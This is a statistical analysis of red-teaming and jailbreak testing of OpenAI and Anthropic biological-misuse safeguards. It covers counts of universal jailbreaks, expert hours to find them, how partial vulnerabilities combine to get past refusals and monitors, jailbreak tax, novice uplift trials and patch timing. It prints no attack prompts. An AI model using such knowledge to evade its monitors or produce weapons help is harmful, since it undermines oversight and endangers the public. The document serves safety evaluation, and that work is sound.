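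Anthropic recognised that its bug bounty would lose much of its value if universal jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere than the bounty paid. It planned to monitor black-market prices and track how many people were actively taking part. It has published neither the prices nor the participation numbers, so an outsider who sees few reports can't tell whether jailbreaks are scarce, participants have lost interest, or someone else is paying more.

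## What outside red teams found

Besides running bounties, developers arranged for specialists to attack their safeguards before launch. These were biologists on contract, red-teaming organisations, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI published numbers from this work, while Anthropic published mainly descriptions.

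### The tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI recruited 16 testers from its earlier biosafety red teaming, all with relevant doctorates. They tested a pre-launch version of the product that included the trained model and early versions of the monitors. Each tester chose a rubric based on OpenAI's threat model and tried to score as high as possible on it. A submission could combine several conversations that were unsafe only as a set, which is realistic because someone building a weapon would piece together answers from many chats.

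The testers made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

Sixteen out of 179 is about 9%, but this isn't an attack success rate, because testers submitted only what they thought worth reporting. The total leaves out most failed attempts and includes complaints about excessive caution. OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts or the hours worked. The 16 could represent 16 separate weaknesses or a single weakness that several testers exploited.

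FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. An attacker may be able to combine such vulnerabilities. For example, a way past the monitors achieves little while the model still refuses, but combined with a way past the refusals it gives a complete jailbreak. FAR.AI judged the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

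The UK institute had the most serious findings. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. CAISI had early access to prototypes too, but OpenAI gave no results from CAISI's biological tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. Both concerned an outsider taking over a user's session, not biology.

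### GPT-5, three weeks later

For GPT-5, OpenAI reported a wider range of tests and, for some of them, the effort involved.

| Testers | Effort disclosed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People holding or pursuing doctorates, comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 | None | gpt-5-thinking safer in 60% of comparisons |
| 19 people with biology doctorates, using the API | About 380 hours in 10 days | 46 potential jailbreaks, 3 of them with practically useful content |
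| FAR.AI, using the API | 80 hours in a week | Several partial vulnerabilities; one possible route past the monitors, with much poorer answers |
| Participants on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports (0.98%) |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Several jailbreaks of the model alone; one past every layer |

In the comparison with o3, a score of 50% would have meant that testers saw no difference. The 95% interval runs from 53% to 67%, so gpt-5-thinking was probably safer, but not by much. In a related exercise, testers tried to get the fullest possible answers to ten rubrics from one model at a time. The models scored similarly, though o3 often disclosed slightly more.

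The API testers produced one report for every eight hours of work, but only one practically useful jailbreak for every 127 hours. These figures are rough because the testers shared a channel and built on one another's discoveries, so all three useful jailbreaks could have come from a single idea. OpenAI concluded that its monitor would have blocked all three. This is weaker evidence than blocking them live, because an attacker whose prompt is blocked can change it and try again. The testers also averaged only 20 hours each, whereas in OpenAI's threat model an attacker persists for weeks or months.

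Gray Swan's 0.98% is a success rate per attempt, and it depends on who took part. If half of the attempts came from beginners who never succeeded, the rate among everyone else would be about 2%. OpenAI sorted the 277 reports into six groups and checked ten examples from each, and the monitor blocked 58 of the 60. Because OpenAI took ten from every group regardless of size, this result doesn't estimate what share of all 277 the monitor would have blocked. Ten examples are also too few to show that the monitor reliably stops a whole group.

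The UK institute's jailbreaks of the model alone did not reduce its capabilities, so the monitors were the only remaining protection. The monitors flagged the content from all but one jailbreak. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card on launch day. It was also still working on some of the weaknesses FAR.AI had reported and planned more fixes after the launch.

### What "all patched" means

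OpenAI said it had patched all seven of the universal attacks on ChatGPT agent. It also said that, before launch, it had either patched the system against each of the 16 submissions above its risk threshold or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It didn't say how many fell into each category. If most of the 16 were allowed, the testers found fewer real failures, but it would then be unclear why allowed content had scored so high on a risk rubric.

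Patching closes known routes, but the number of jailbreaks fixed doesn't show how many remain, as was also true of those OpenAI fixed before launching GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after launch. It considered the risk low enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried might lose their accounts, and the company expected to respond to any that became public.

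GPT-5 used the same monitors as ChatGPT agent. Within three weeks of reporting the seven patches, OpenAI disclosed another jailbreak, this time in GPT-5, that got past every layer. Because the underlying model was different, this doesn't prove that ChatGPT agent had the same vulnerability, but it does show that the seven patches had not made the monitors impossible to evade.

OpenAI published only the total of seven attacks, not how many the institute found in each round. A falling count might have meant that the institute was running out of attacks to find, while a steady one would suggest that many remained. OpenAI did report the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags.

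Two teams working separately on the same version could provide an actual estimate of the number left, using a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (number found by team A) × (number found by team B) / (number found by both)

If one team found seven universal attacks and another found four, with two found by both, the estimated total would be 14. The teams would have found nine between them, leaving about five undiscovered. If the first team had found all four of the second team's attacks, the estimate would be seven, with none left. The method tends to underestimate the total when some attacks are much easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. OpenAI used several teams but did not publish how far their findings overlapped.

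### How access, hours and early versions change the count

The UK institute worked under conditions that no ordinary attacker would have. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the monitors' written reasoning. It also switched off account bans during testing. When a prompt failed, the institute could read why the monitor had flagged it, while an outsider would have seen only a refusal.

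Because of this access, the institute probably found more attacks than an equally skilled outsider would have in the same time. The attacks are just as serious, though, since someone who obtained a finished jailbreak might be able to use it without seeing the monitor's reasoning.

Account bans hinder developing an attack more than using a finished one, because development usually takes many failed attempts. OpenAI tested its enforcement process by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. The process queued every tester active on those days for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. The testers had been attacking intensively and had little reason to hide it, so a patient attacker who spread the work over several accounts would be harder to catch.

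The count also depends on which version was tested. The institute began with o3 and an older set of safeguards, and the system kept changing throughout the tests. The seven are the attacks that OpenAI could later reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT agent, which the public never used. Later improvements might have blocked some of them anyway, but any weakness that OpenAI introduced late in development had undergone less testing.

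The number of hours it took to find the seven universal attacks is unknown. OpenAI mentioned more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing across three campaigns, but the two system cards account for only about 500 hours of outside testing, 380 by the API testers and 120 by FAR.AI. Finding seven in 100 hours would mean that the safeguards were fairly easy to break, whereas finding seven in 3,000 hours would be much more reassuring.

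OpenAI also said the UK institute sent it "more than a dozen" vulnerability reports between May and August. That number can exceed the seven universal attacks because a vulnerability report need not describe a universal attack. Some of the reports led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, while others exposed faults in how it had configured the product or enforced its policies. Tests of a classifier on its own would have missed the configuration faults.

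### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic had outside partners test its classifiers before launching them with Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards report combines their findings with those from the bug bounty, so readers can't tell which came from the partners. The answers that attackers extracted were usually much worse than those from a model without safeguards, though Anthropic said this varied.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) reports that both government bodies tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after deployment, including universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards against a whole class of attack, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left similar ones open. The testers also built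 an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic said it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

The testers had at least as much help as they had at OpenAI. Anthropic gave them models at every level of protection, from none to full, documents about its safeguards and known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. With the scores, a tester can tell whether a change to a prompt has brought it closer to getting through, even when the classifier still blocks it.

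Anthropic gave no counts or hours and didn't say which jailbreaks worked on a released product and which worked only on a prototype, so its account is less useful than OpenAI's for judging how strong the safeguards were. There is no Anthropic count to compare with OpenAI's low one, and Anthropic's frank description of several failures is not a sign that its system was weaker. A later Anthropic system card lists further red teaming with CAISI, but under tests of biological capability, which concern what the model can do rather than how well its safeguards hold.

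The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The results for each product therefore come from the company that made it.

### Hours of expert work to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers systems from several companies without naming them. It states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These attacks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

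The time needed to find universal jailbreaks varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack. The later system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute credited the additional layers of safeguards that several companies had introduced, such as real-time monitors, and their greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

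In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on safeguards at the institute, said that recent models from different companies could take from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. On one model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, but those for other kinds of harm took only ten minutes. A company can therefore accurately report strong biological safeguards in a system card while users post genuine examples of other harmful answers from the same model.

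These times are easier to compare than the companies' own figures, which depend on each company's choice of prompts and definition of harm. In each test, the same team at the institute looks for a universal attack, one that gets the system to comply with most of the harmful requests. Hours of expert work also approximate the effort needed to develop an attack, which is what a defender wants to know.

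Davies himself called the measure "pretty rough". One problem is that each time comes from a single search, and searches involve luck. If two systems were equally hard to break and discovery times followed an exponential distribution, the chance that the second would take at least *r* times as long as the first would be:

probability = 1 / (1 + *r*)

For a ratio of 40, this is about 2.4%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two systems. For the tenfold gap between companies, it is about 9%, which is much weaker evidence of a real difference. The exponential model probably overstates the role of luck in the first case, since an expert who already knows a working attack doesn't have to search for one.

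Differences in access can also distort the times. If one company let the institute read its monitor's reasoning and another didn't, the institute would break the first company's system sooner even if the two were equally strong. The institute hasn't published what access it had to each anonymous system. Its experts also gain experience, which should shorten later searches, so the 40-fold increase may understate how much the safeguards improved.

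Seven hours is still less than one working day, and short compared with the weeks or months in the developers' threat models, although the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The institute also cautioned that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The seven hours can't be compared with the roughly 50 hours that successful entrants needed in Anthropic's public challenge, because those entrants had different skills, questions and access.

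The institute found little sign that safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public competition on the security of AI agents, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. That competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so it is indirect evidence about biology. The result is consistent with the institute's view that robustness depends mainly on how much work a company puts into its defences. Davies expected attackers to keep improving as well, and thought the field was a long way from solving the problem.

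In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reported a comparable time for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The UK institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The card gives no expert hours for the biological safeguards.

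## How much capability survives a successful jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a safeguard's value also depends on what attackers get after breaking it. Many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, because the model has to process the jailbreak as well as the question and may make mistakes or leave out detail.

In its case for releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concentrated on jailbreaks that largely preserve the model's abilities, because novices need reliable answers. All the universal jailbreaks its testers had found appeared to degrade the model, and Anthropic counted this as a second reason the risk was lower, besides the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. The company conceded in a footnote that it was often unclear whether the degradation was minor, and that a jailbreak could still be highly effective if so.

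Researchers call the loss the jailbreak tax, a term from Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They defined it as:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy of the unguarded model − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy of the unguarded model

If an unguarded model gets 80% of questions right and a jailbroken one gets 60%, the jailbreak tax, or the share of accuracy lost, is 25%. The calculation excludes questions the jailbroken model still refuses, so it measures how much the jailbreak degrades answers, separately from how often it fails.

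Only an expert can judge whether a weapons answer is correct, so Nikolić and colleagues used harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They made models refuse these questions, broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. Some jailbreaks had almost no effect on accuracy, while others reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Jailbreaks that were equally good at getting past refusals could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. The models were from the Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 generations, so the exact figures are out of date. The wide spread is still a problem for Anthropic's argument, because an attacker who knows several working jailbreaks will use the one that reduces accuracy least.

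### Scores that stopped at the pass mark

Anthropic's first evidence of degradation came from its public challenge in February 2025. The company compared passing jailbroken answers to each of the eight questions with answers from a helpful-only model, scoring each answer by the number of expected details it contained.

| Question | Pass mark | Average jailbroken answer | Average helpful-only answer | Jailbroken as share of helpful-only |
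|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher than the jailbroken ones, but the jailbroken answers scored higher on the second question. This doesn't mean that a jailbreak improved the model, because the jailbroken average includes only answers that reached the pass mark of 4, while the helpful-only average of 4.4 presumably includes weaker answers too.

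On the other questions, the scores mostly reflect where the entrants stopped, because they moved on once an answer had passed. On six of the eight questions, the jailbroken average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark. On question eight it equals the pass mark, so practically every passing answer must have scored the minimum. Anthropic acknowledged that this early stopping probably explains much of the gap. Question six is slightly better evidence of real degradation, although entrants had no reason to improve their passing answers there either. Those answers averaged two points above the mark and still had only 63% of the detail of the helpful-only answers.

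Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Claude Opus 4 on a fixed exam, GPQA Diamond. The model normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks of a kind that had bypassed the previous generation of classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%, with jailbreak taxes of about 56% and 34% respectively.

Those percentages understate the loss, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. Opus 4 normally scored about 49 points above chance. The first attack cut this margin to seven points, and the second cut it to 24. Cunningham and colleagues still found the result worrying. They thought attackers could probably develop other attacks that preserved more of the model's capability, since these two differed so much in the damage they did.

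### Anthropic's trial with 24 novices

Anthropic ran a trial to test whether worse answers actually hold a person back, which an exam score can't show. The 24 participants had STEM backgrounds but no experience in biology. Each had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak for them.

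Staff with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans against a fixed rubric. People with the helpful-only model scored significantly higher than both other groups. People with the jailbroken model did about as well as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak came with a significant loss of capability, but warned against assuming the same of all jailbreaks.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the jailbreak gave people less help than an unguarded model would have. It is weak evidence that the jailbreak gave them no help, because groups of eight can reveal only very large differences. Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest effect that a trial would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance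 level, is roughly:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

With eight people per group, the smallest effect a trial could reliably detect is about 1.4 standard deviations, or about 1.5 by a more exact calculation for small samples. At 1.5, the average person with the jailbreak would outscore about 93% of the internet-only group. The trial would miss an effect of 0.8, which is large by the usual convention, about 70% of the time. Even if the two groups had the same average, the 95% interval would run from about 1.1 standard deviations worse to 1.1 better. A trial would need about 64 people per group to reliably detect a medium effect of 0.5.

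The small groups matter less for the comparison with the unguarded model, because that difference was statistically significant. To be significant on an ordinary two-sided test, the gap must have been at least about 1.1 standard deviations. Small trials tend to exaggerate the differences they find, so the true gap may have been smaller.

Technical problems at the start gave the jailbreak group an extra day, which should have helped them and makes their low scores more striking. But a faulty or awkward tool could have slowed them down, and their scores would then reflect that inconvenience as well as worse answers. Anthropic did confirm that participants could get relevant virology answers with the tool. Someone who adapted a jailbreak to each question might have got more useful answers from the model than people using a ready-made tool.

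### OpenAI's one-hour quizzes

OpenAI tested more people before launching ChatGPT agent, but it gave them no jailbreak and measured what novices could get from the product with its safeguards in place. The participants were contractors with backgrounds in STEM fields other than biology, and they had at least a day to get used to the product. Each then took two 60-minute quizzes, one about abrin, a toxin, and one about anthrax. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and both search engines and ChatGPT agent for the other. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, with partial credit for specific and complete answers.

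| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 | −3 to +15 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 | −13 to +11 |

OpenAI reported that the agent did not have a large effect. OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than a *d* of 0.6, and the results were far from significant, with p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These results do not show that the effect was zero. An improvement of half a standard deviation would be a useful amount of help and still fall below the 0.6 threshold.

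The p-values are close enough to 1 to support OpenAI's narrower claim. A p-value of 0.95 on a test of whether the effect is above 0.6 corresponds to 0.05 on a test of whether it is below 0.6, and 0.99 corresponds to 0.01. The published averages imply an effect size (*d*) of about 0.25 for abrin (95% interval roughly −0.2 to 0.7) and near zero for anthrax (about −0.5 to 0.4), so the abrin results are compatible with a moderate benefit.

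The group sizes suggest that people who took one quiz without the agent took the other with it. If so, averaging the two differences cancels any gap in ability between the two sets of people, and the estimated gain is about 2.5 points. Tiredness or practice could have shifted this figure if the quiz with the agent always came second.

The main weakness is that OpenAI had no group using a helpful-only model. The small gain might mean that the safeguards withheld the useful material, or that an hour was too short for any model to help much. Anthropic's trial could separate these explanations because its helpful-only model clearly helped users.

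OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise was an imperfect proxy for real conditions, but cited the result as its reason for thinking there was little risk that users could piece together dangerous information over many sessions. Hour-long quizzes are poor evidence for that, particularly since attackers in OpenAI's own threat model persist for weeks or months.

### Larger trials without a jailbreak

Even a much larger trial can leave the amount of uplift uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on practical tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to also use leading language models with the safety classifiers switched off.

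Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes among 153 people, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

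If mid-2025 models with their classifiers off gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, even a jailbreak that left a model's capability intact could not have given them much more. That is reassuring about the 2025 launches, but it is evidence about the models' limits, not their safeguards.

Novices gained much more on work they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study used eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. But the tasks were benchmark questions, not attempts to build a weapon, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which had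 ASL-3 protections.

Zhang and colleagues criticised earlier uplift trials for having only eight to ten participants. Their own study had 57, but only ten did the written and multiple-choice tasks, each completing many of these tasks over two months.

They also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. So a novice can fail to get a model's best work even without a jailbreak, and a drop in the model's accuracy may not reduce what the person achieves by the same amount. The person might not have used the lost ability anyway, or might be unable to spot the extra errors.

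### How losses add up over 50 steps

A moderate loss of detail could matter a great deal if an attacker needs good answers at every stage of a long project. To illustrate this, Sharma and colleagues added success rates to their toy calculation, in which each step brings a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of partial detail. They assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time with less:

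chance of completing a step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, a novice with an unguarded model would succeed with probability 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. With the safeguards, the probability would be 0.77^50, or about two in a million, which is roughly 36,000 times lower.

Sharma and colleagues sampled from the model and reported a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. The reduction based on averages is smaller, at 36,000-fold, because a few lucky attackers who get full detail at nearly every step raise the average chance of success. In a typical project, 20 of the 50 steps would lose detail, giving a reduction of 1.9 to the power 20, or about 380,000-fold, which is above the published median.

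The result depends very heavily on how often a jailbreak costs the attacker detail:

| Share of steps that lose half their detail | Reduction over 10 steps | Reduction over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 10% | 1.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 20% | 2.7-fold | 145-fold |
| 40% | 8-fold | 36,000-fold |

If only 5% of steps lose detail, the safeguards reduce the chance of success about threefold, even over 50 steps. A better jailbreak could therefore remove nearly all of the protection that degraded answers provide in the model.

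These figures treat the steps as independent. At the opposite extreme, the attacker uses one jailbreak throughout, which has a 60% chance of giving full detail at every step and a 40% chance of giving half the detail at every step. Almost all successes then come from the case where the jailbreak gives full detail, and the overall chance of success falls from 7.7% to 4.6%. This is only a 1.7-fold reduction, although the average loss of detail is the same as when the steps are independent. The truth is probably between these extremes, since some questions in the bounty were much harder to jailbreak than others.

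Retries weaken the protection too. If a novice could attempt each step three times, with independent chances of success, the 36,000-fold reduction would shrink to about 13-fold. But a failed laboratory attempt may take weeks, and a novice may not know which step went wrong. A retry with the same incomplete instructions may also fail for the same reason.

Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. The 60% comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who had feedback on which answers passed. Sharma and colleagues thought it overstated what a real attacker could do. The success rates of 95%, 50% and 5% are their assumptions, and nobody has measured how much a missing detail lowers a novice's chance of completing a step.

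### Newer models lose less

Anthropic researchers later measured the jailbreak tax at a much larger scale, and their results weaken the company's 2025 argument. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty participants and professional red-teamers, on five Claude models, one of which was run at two settings. The researchers gave the models five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology. They tried ten ways of wording the request for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

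| Model | Average score without a jailbreak | Average score under the jailbreaks | Average share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

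Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, lost about a quarter of its score when jailbroken. The argument that jailbreaks degrade answers had some force at the 2025 launches, but it has weakened since because more capable models handle the extra difficulty a jailbreak adds better.

The share of capability lost also understates how much more jailbroken models can now do, because newer models start from a higher level. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning scored 76.5% under the jailbreaks, higher than Sonnet 4.5 scored without one. A slightly impaired new model can therefore give a novice more useful answers than an unimpaired older one.

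The averages don't show how much the loss varied between tasks. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost nothing on questions about laboratory protocols, but fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on questions about designing cloning experiments. Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores nearly twice as much on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, as on the biology questions in WMDP, which mostly test recall. The GPQA results for Claude Opus 4 may therefore overstate how much capability an attacker who mainly needed facts would have lost.

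The average over 28 jailbreaks also includes many that an attacker could not use, because most of them do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. One attack in the study evaded the deployed classifiers and reduced the guarded models' performance by less than 5%. The reassuring part of Anthropic's argument depended on jailbreaks that evade a safeguard also making the model's answers poor, which this attack did not do.

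The study's limits could make the loss look too small. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions and assumed that the losses would carry over to dangerous ones. A model can choose the right option from a list without being able to write complete and accurate instructions, so jailbreaks might damage long answers more than these tests show. The researchers tested models from only one company but expected the trend to hold elsewhere.

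Jailbreaks reduced the model's capability much more when it had to carry out long tasks itself. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 work through 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. This loss of capability may therefore still offer some protection against attackers who want the model to do the work for them. But the researchers had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly to this kind of task, and they thought a more skilled attacker might preserve more of the model's capability.

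Zhu and colleagues recommended that safety cases for leading models not assume that jailbreaks cause a meaningful loss of capability. A developer claiming such a loss should test the particular model, jailbreak and task. Anthropic's trial with 24 novices did this for one jailbreak in 2025, but newer models retain so much more capability when jailbroken that the trial's result can't be applied to them.

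## How quickly new jailbreaks are found and closed

How long a jailbreak keeps working matters more with newer models, because they remain capable when jailbroken. Anthropic and OpenAI both expected people to find new jailbreaks after launch, and planned to detect and block them quickly and ban the people using them.

### How a developer finds out

At launch, Anthropic used offline monitoring, which scans conversations after the model has answered. An offline monitor can be larger and slower than a live classifier because no user is waiting for it, so it should catch more. It runs too late to block an answer, but it can show how often the live classifiers fail and provide examples for retraining them. Privacy and data-retention limits restrict what it can scan.

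Warnings of new jailbreaks also come from bounty participants, red teams and threat intelligence. For threat intelligence, Anthropic pays contractors to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for access keys stolen from customers who are exempt from the classifiers. OpenAI watches social media, its own bounty program and live traffic. Its remediation team confirms that a reported jailbreak works and that the monitors missed it, then patches the monitors and considers whether the model needs retraining. OpenAI's system card gives no repair times.

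According to Anthropic's safeguards report, adjusting the classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, while an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may require a redesign lasting weeks to months. The universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards presumably required the slower kind of repair.

By February 2026, Anthropic had given offline monitoring a lower priority because it wasn't "actionable enough", which left the company more dependent on outsiders' reports. Later that year, it listed offline monitoring among Fable 5's protections against misuse for cyberattacks. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was also moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which would let it detect projects whose individual requests look harmless.

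### Retraining on variants of an attack

The faster repairs use a method from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises the strategy behind one successful jailbreak, then writes many new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. The developer then retrains a classifier on these prompts, along with harmless queries.

Peng and colleagues tested how well a developer could block six jailbreak strategies after seeing one example of each, using 1,000 model-written variants per strategy. Their best classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on modified versions it had not seen. The share of the original success rate that remained was therefore about 16 times higher for the modified attacks. Generating more variants helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.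 The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, so it did not test detection.

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from the red teaming that Sharma and colleagues had organised. It split the prompts by date, trained on variants of the earlier half and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, or from roughly 880 successes to 42 if each half had 8,000 prompts. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took 1 to 2 hours, but deployment could add days. (Wrongful blocks of advanced biology questions also rose.)

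Splitting by date is better than splitting at random, which would put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. But both halves came from one campaign, and participants who had found a promising attack probably kept refining it. The test is good evidence that retraining stops people from reusing an attack or modifying it slightly, but much weaker evidence about new attacks, because nobody in the later half was trying to beat the retrained classifier.

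Suppose 95% of the later successes reused earlier ideas and 5% were new. A classifier that blocked all the reused ideas and none of the new ones would reduce the success rate to 0.55%, almost exactly Anthropic's result.

The 11% starting point is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic didn't specify which safeguards were active. Sharma and colleagues had measured about 14% with refusal training alone and 0.5% with both classifiers, on a sample of prompts from their bounty. If the 11% came from a system with no trained classifier, much of the twentyfold improvement could come simply from having one. A better test would let the same people attack the retrained system and record how long they took to find another jailbreak.

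### The forecast of one day in five to ten

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less" (at most 10–20% of days). It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if someone could readily find it with an internet search, and as highly effective if it did not degrade the model's answers too much.

Anthropic gave reasons for the forecast but no calculation. It expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find and quick to fix. It also thought relatively few people would look for them, since the classifiers covered a narrow subject and legitimate users could apply for exemptions. Fixing one jailbreak might protect against others, because training against one category of jailbreak had sometimes helped against categories the classifiers had not been trained on.

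The forecast depends on two quantities:

share of days exposed = average time open / average interval between appearances

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and stays open for three, the system is exposed on 10% of days. Slower repairs are tolerable only if jailbreaks are rarer:

| Average time open | Interval that gives 20% exposure | Interval that gives 10% exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
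| 3 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 10 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| 45 days | 225 days | 450 days |

The formula holds only if no two jailbreaks are open at once. If they appear at random and can overlap, the share is 1 − e^(−*r*), where *r* is the ratio above. When *r* is 0.1, this gives 9.5%, so the correction is small unless *r* is large.

A few slow repairs can account for most of the average repair time. If nine jailbreaks each stay open for two days and a tenth needs a 60-day redesign, the average is 7.8 days. If a new jailbreak appeared every 30 days, the system would be exposed about 26% of the time, which is more than Anthropic forecast.

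The time a jailbreak stays open is counted from when it becomes public, which may be long before the developer hears of it. That time includes detection, diagnosis, retraining, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic published typical durations only for retraining and evaluation, which together take at most 2 hours and 40 minutes, or less than 4% of a three-day repair. It did not publish how long jailbreaks went unnoticed, how long deployment took on average or how often it expected new jailbreaks to appear.

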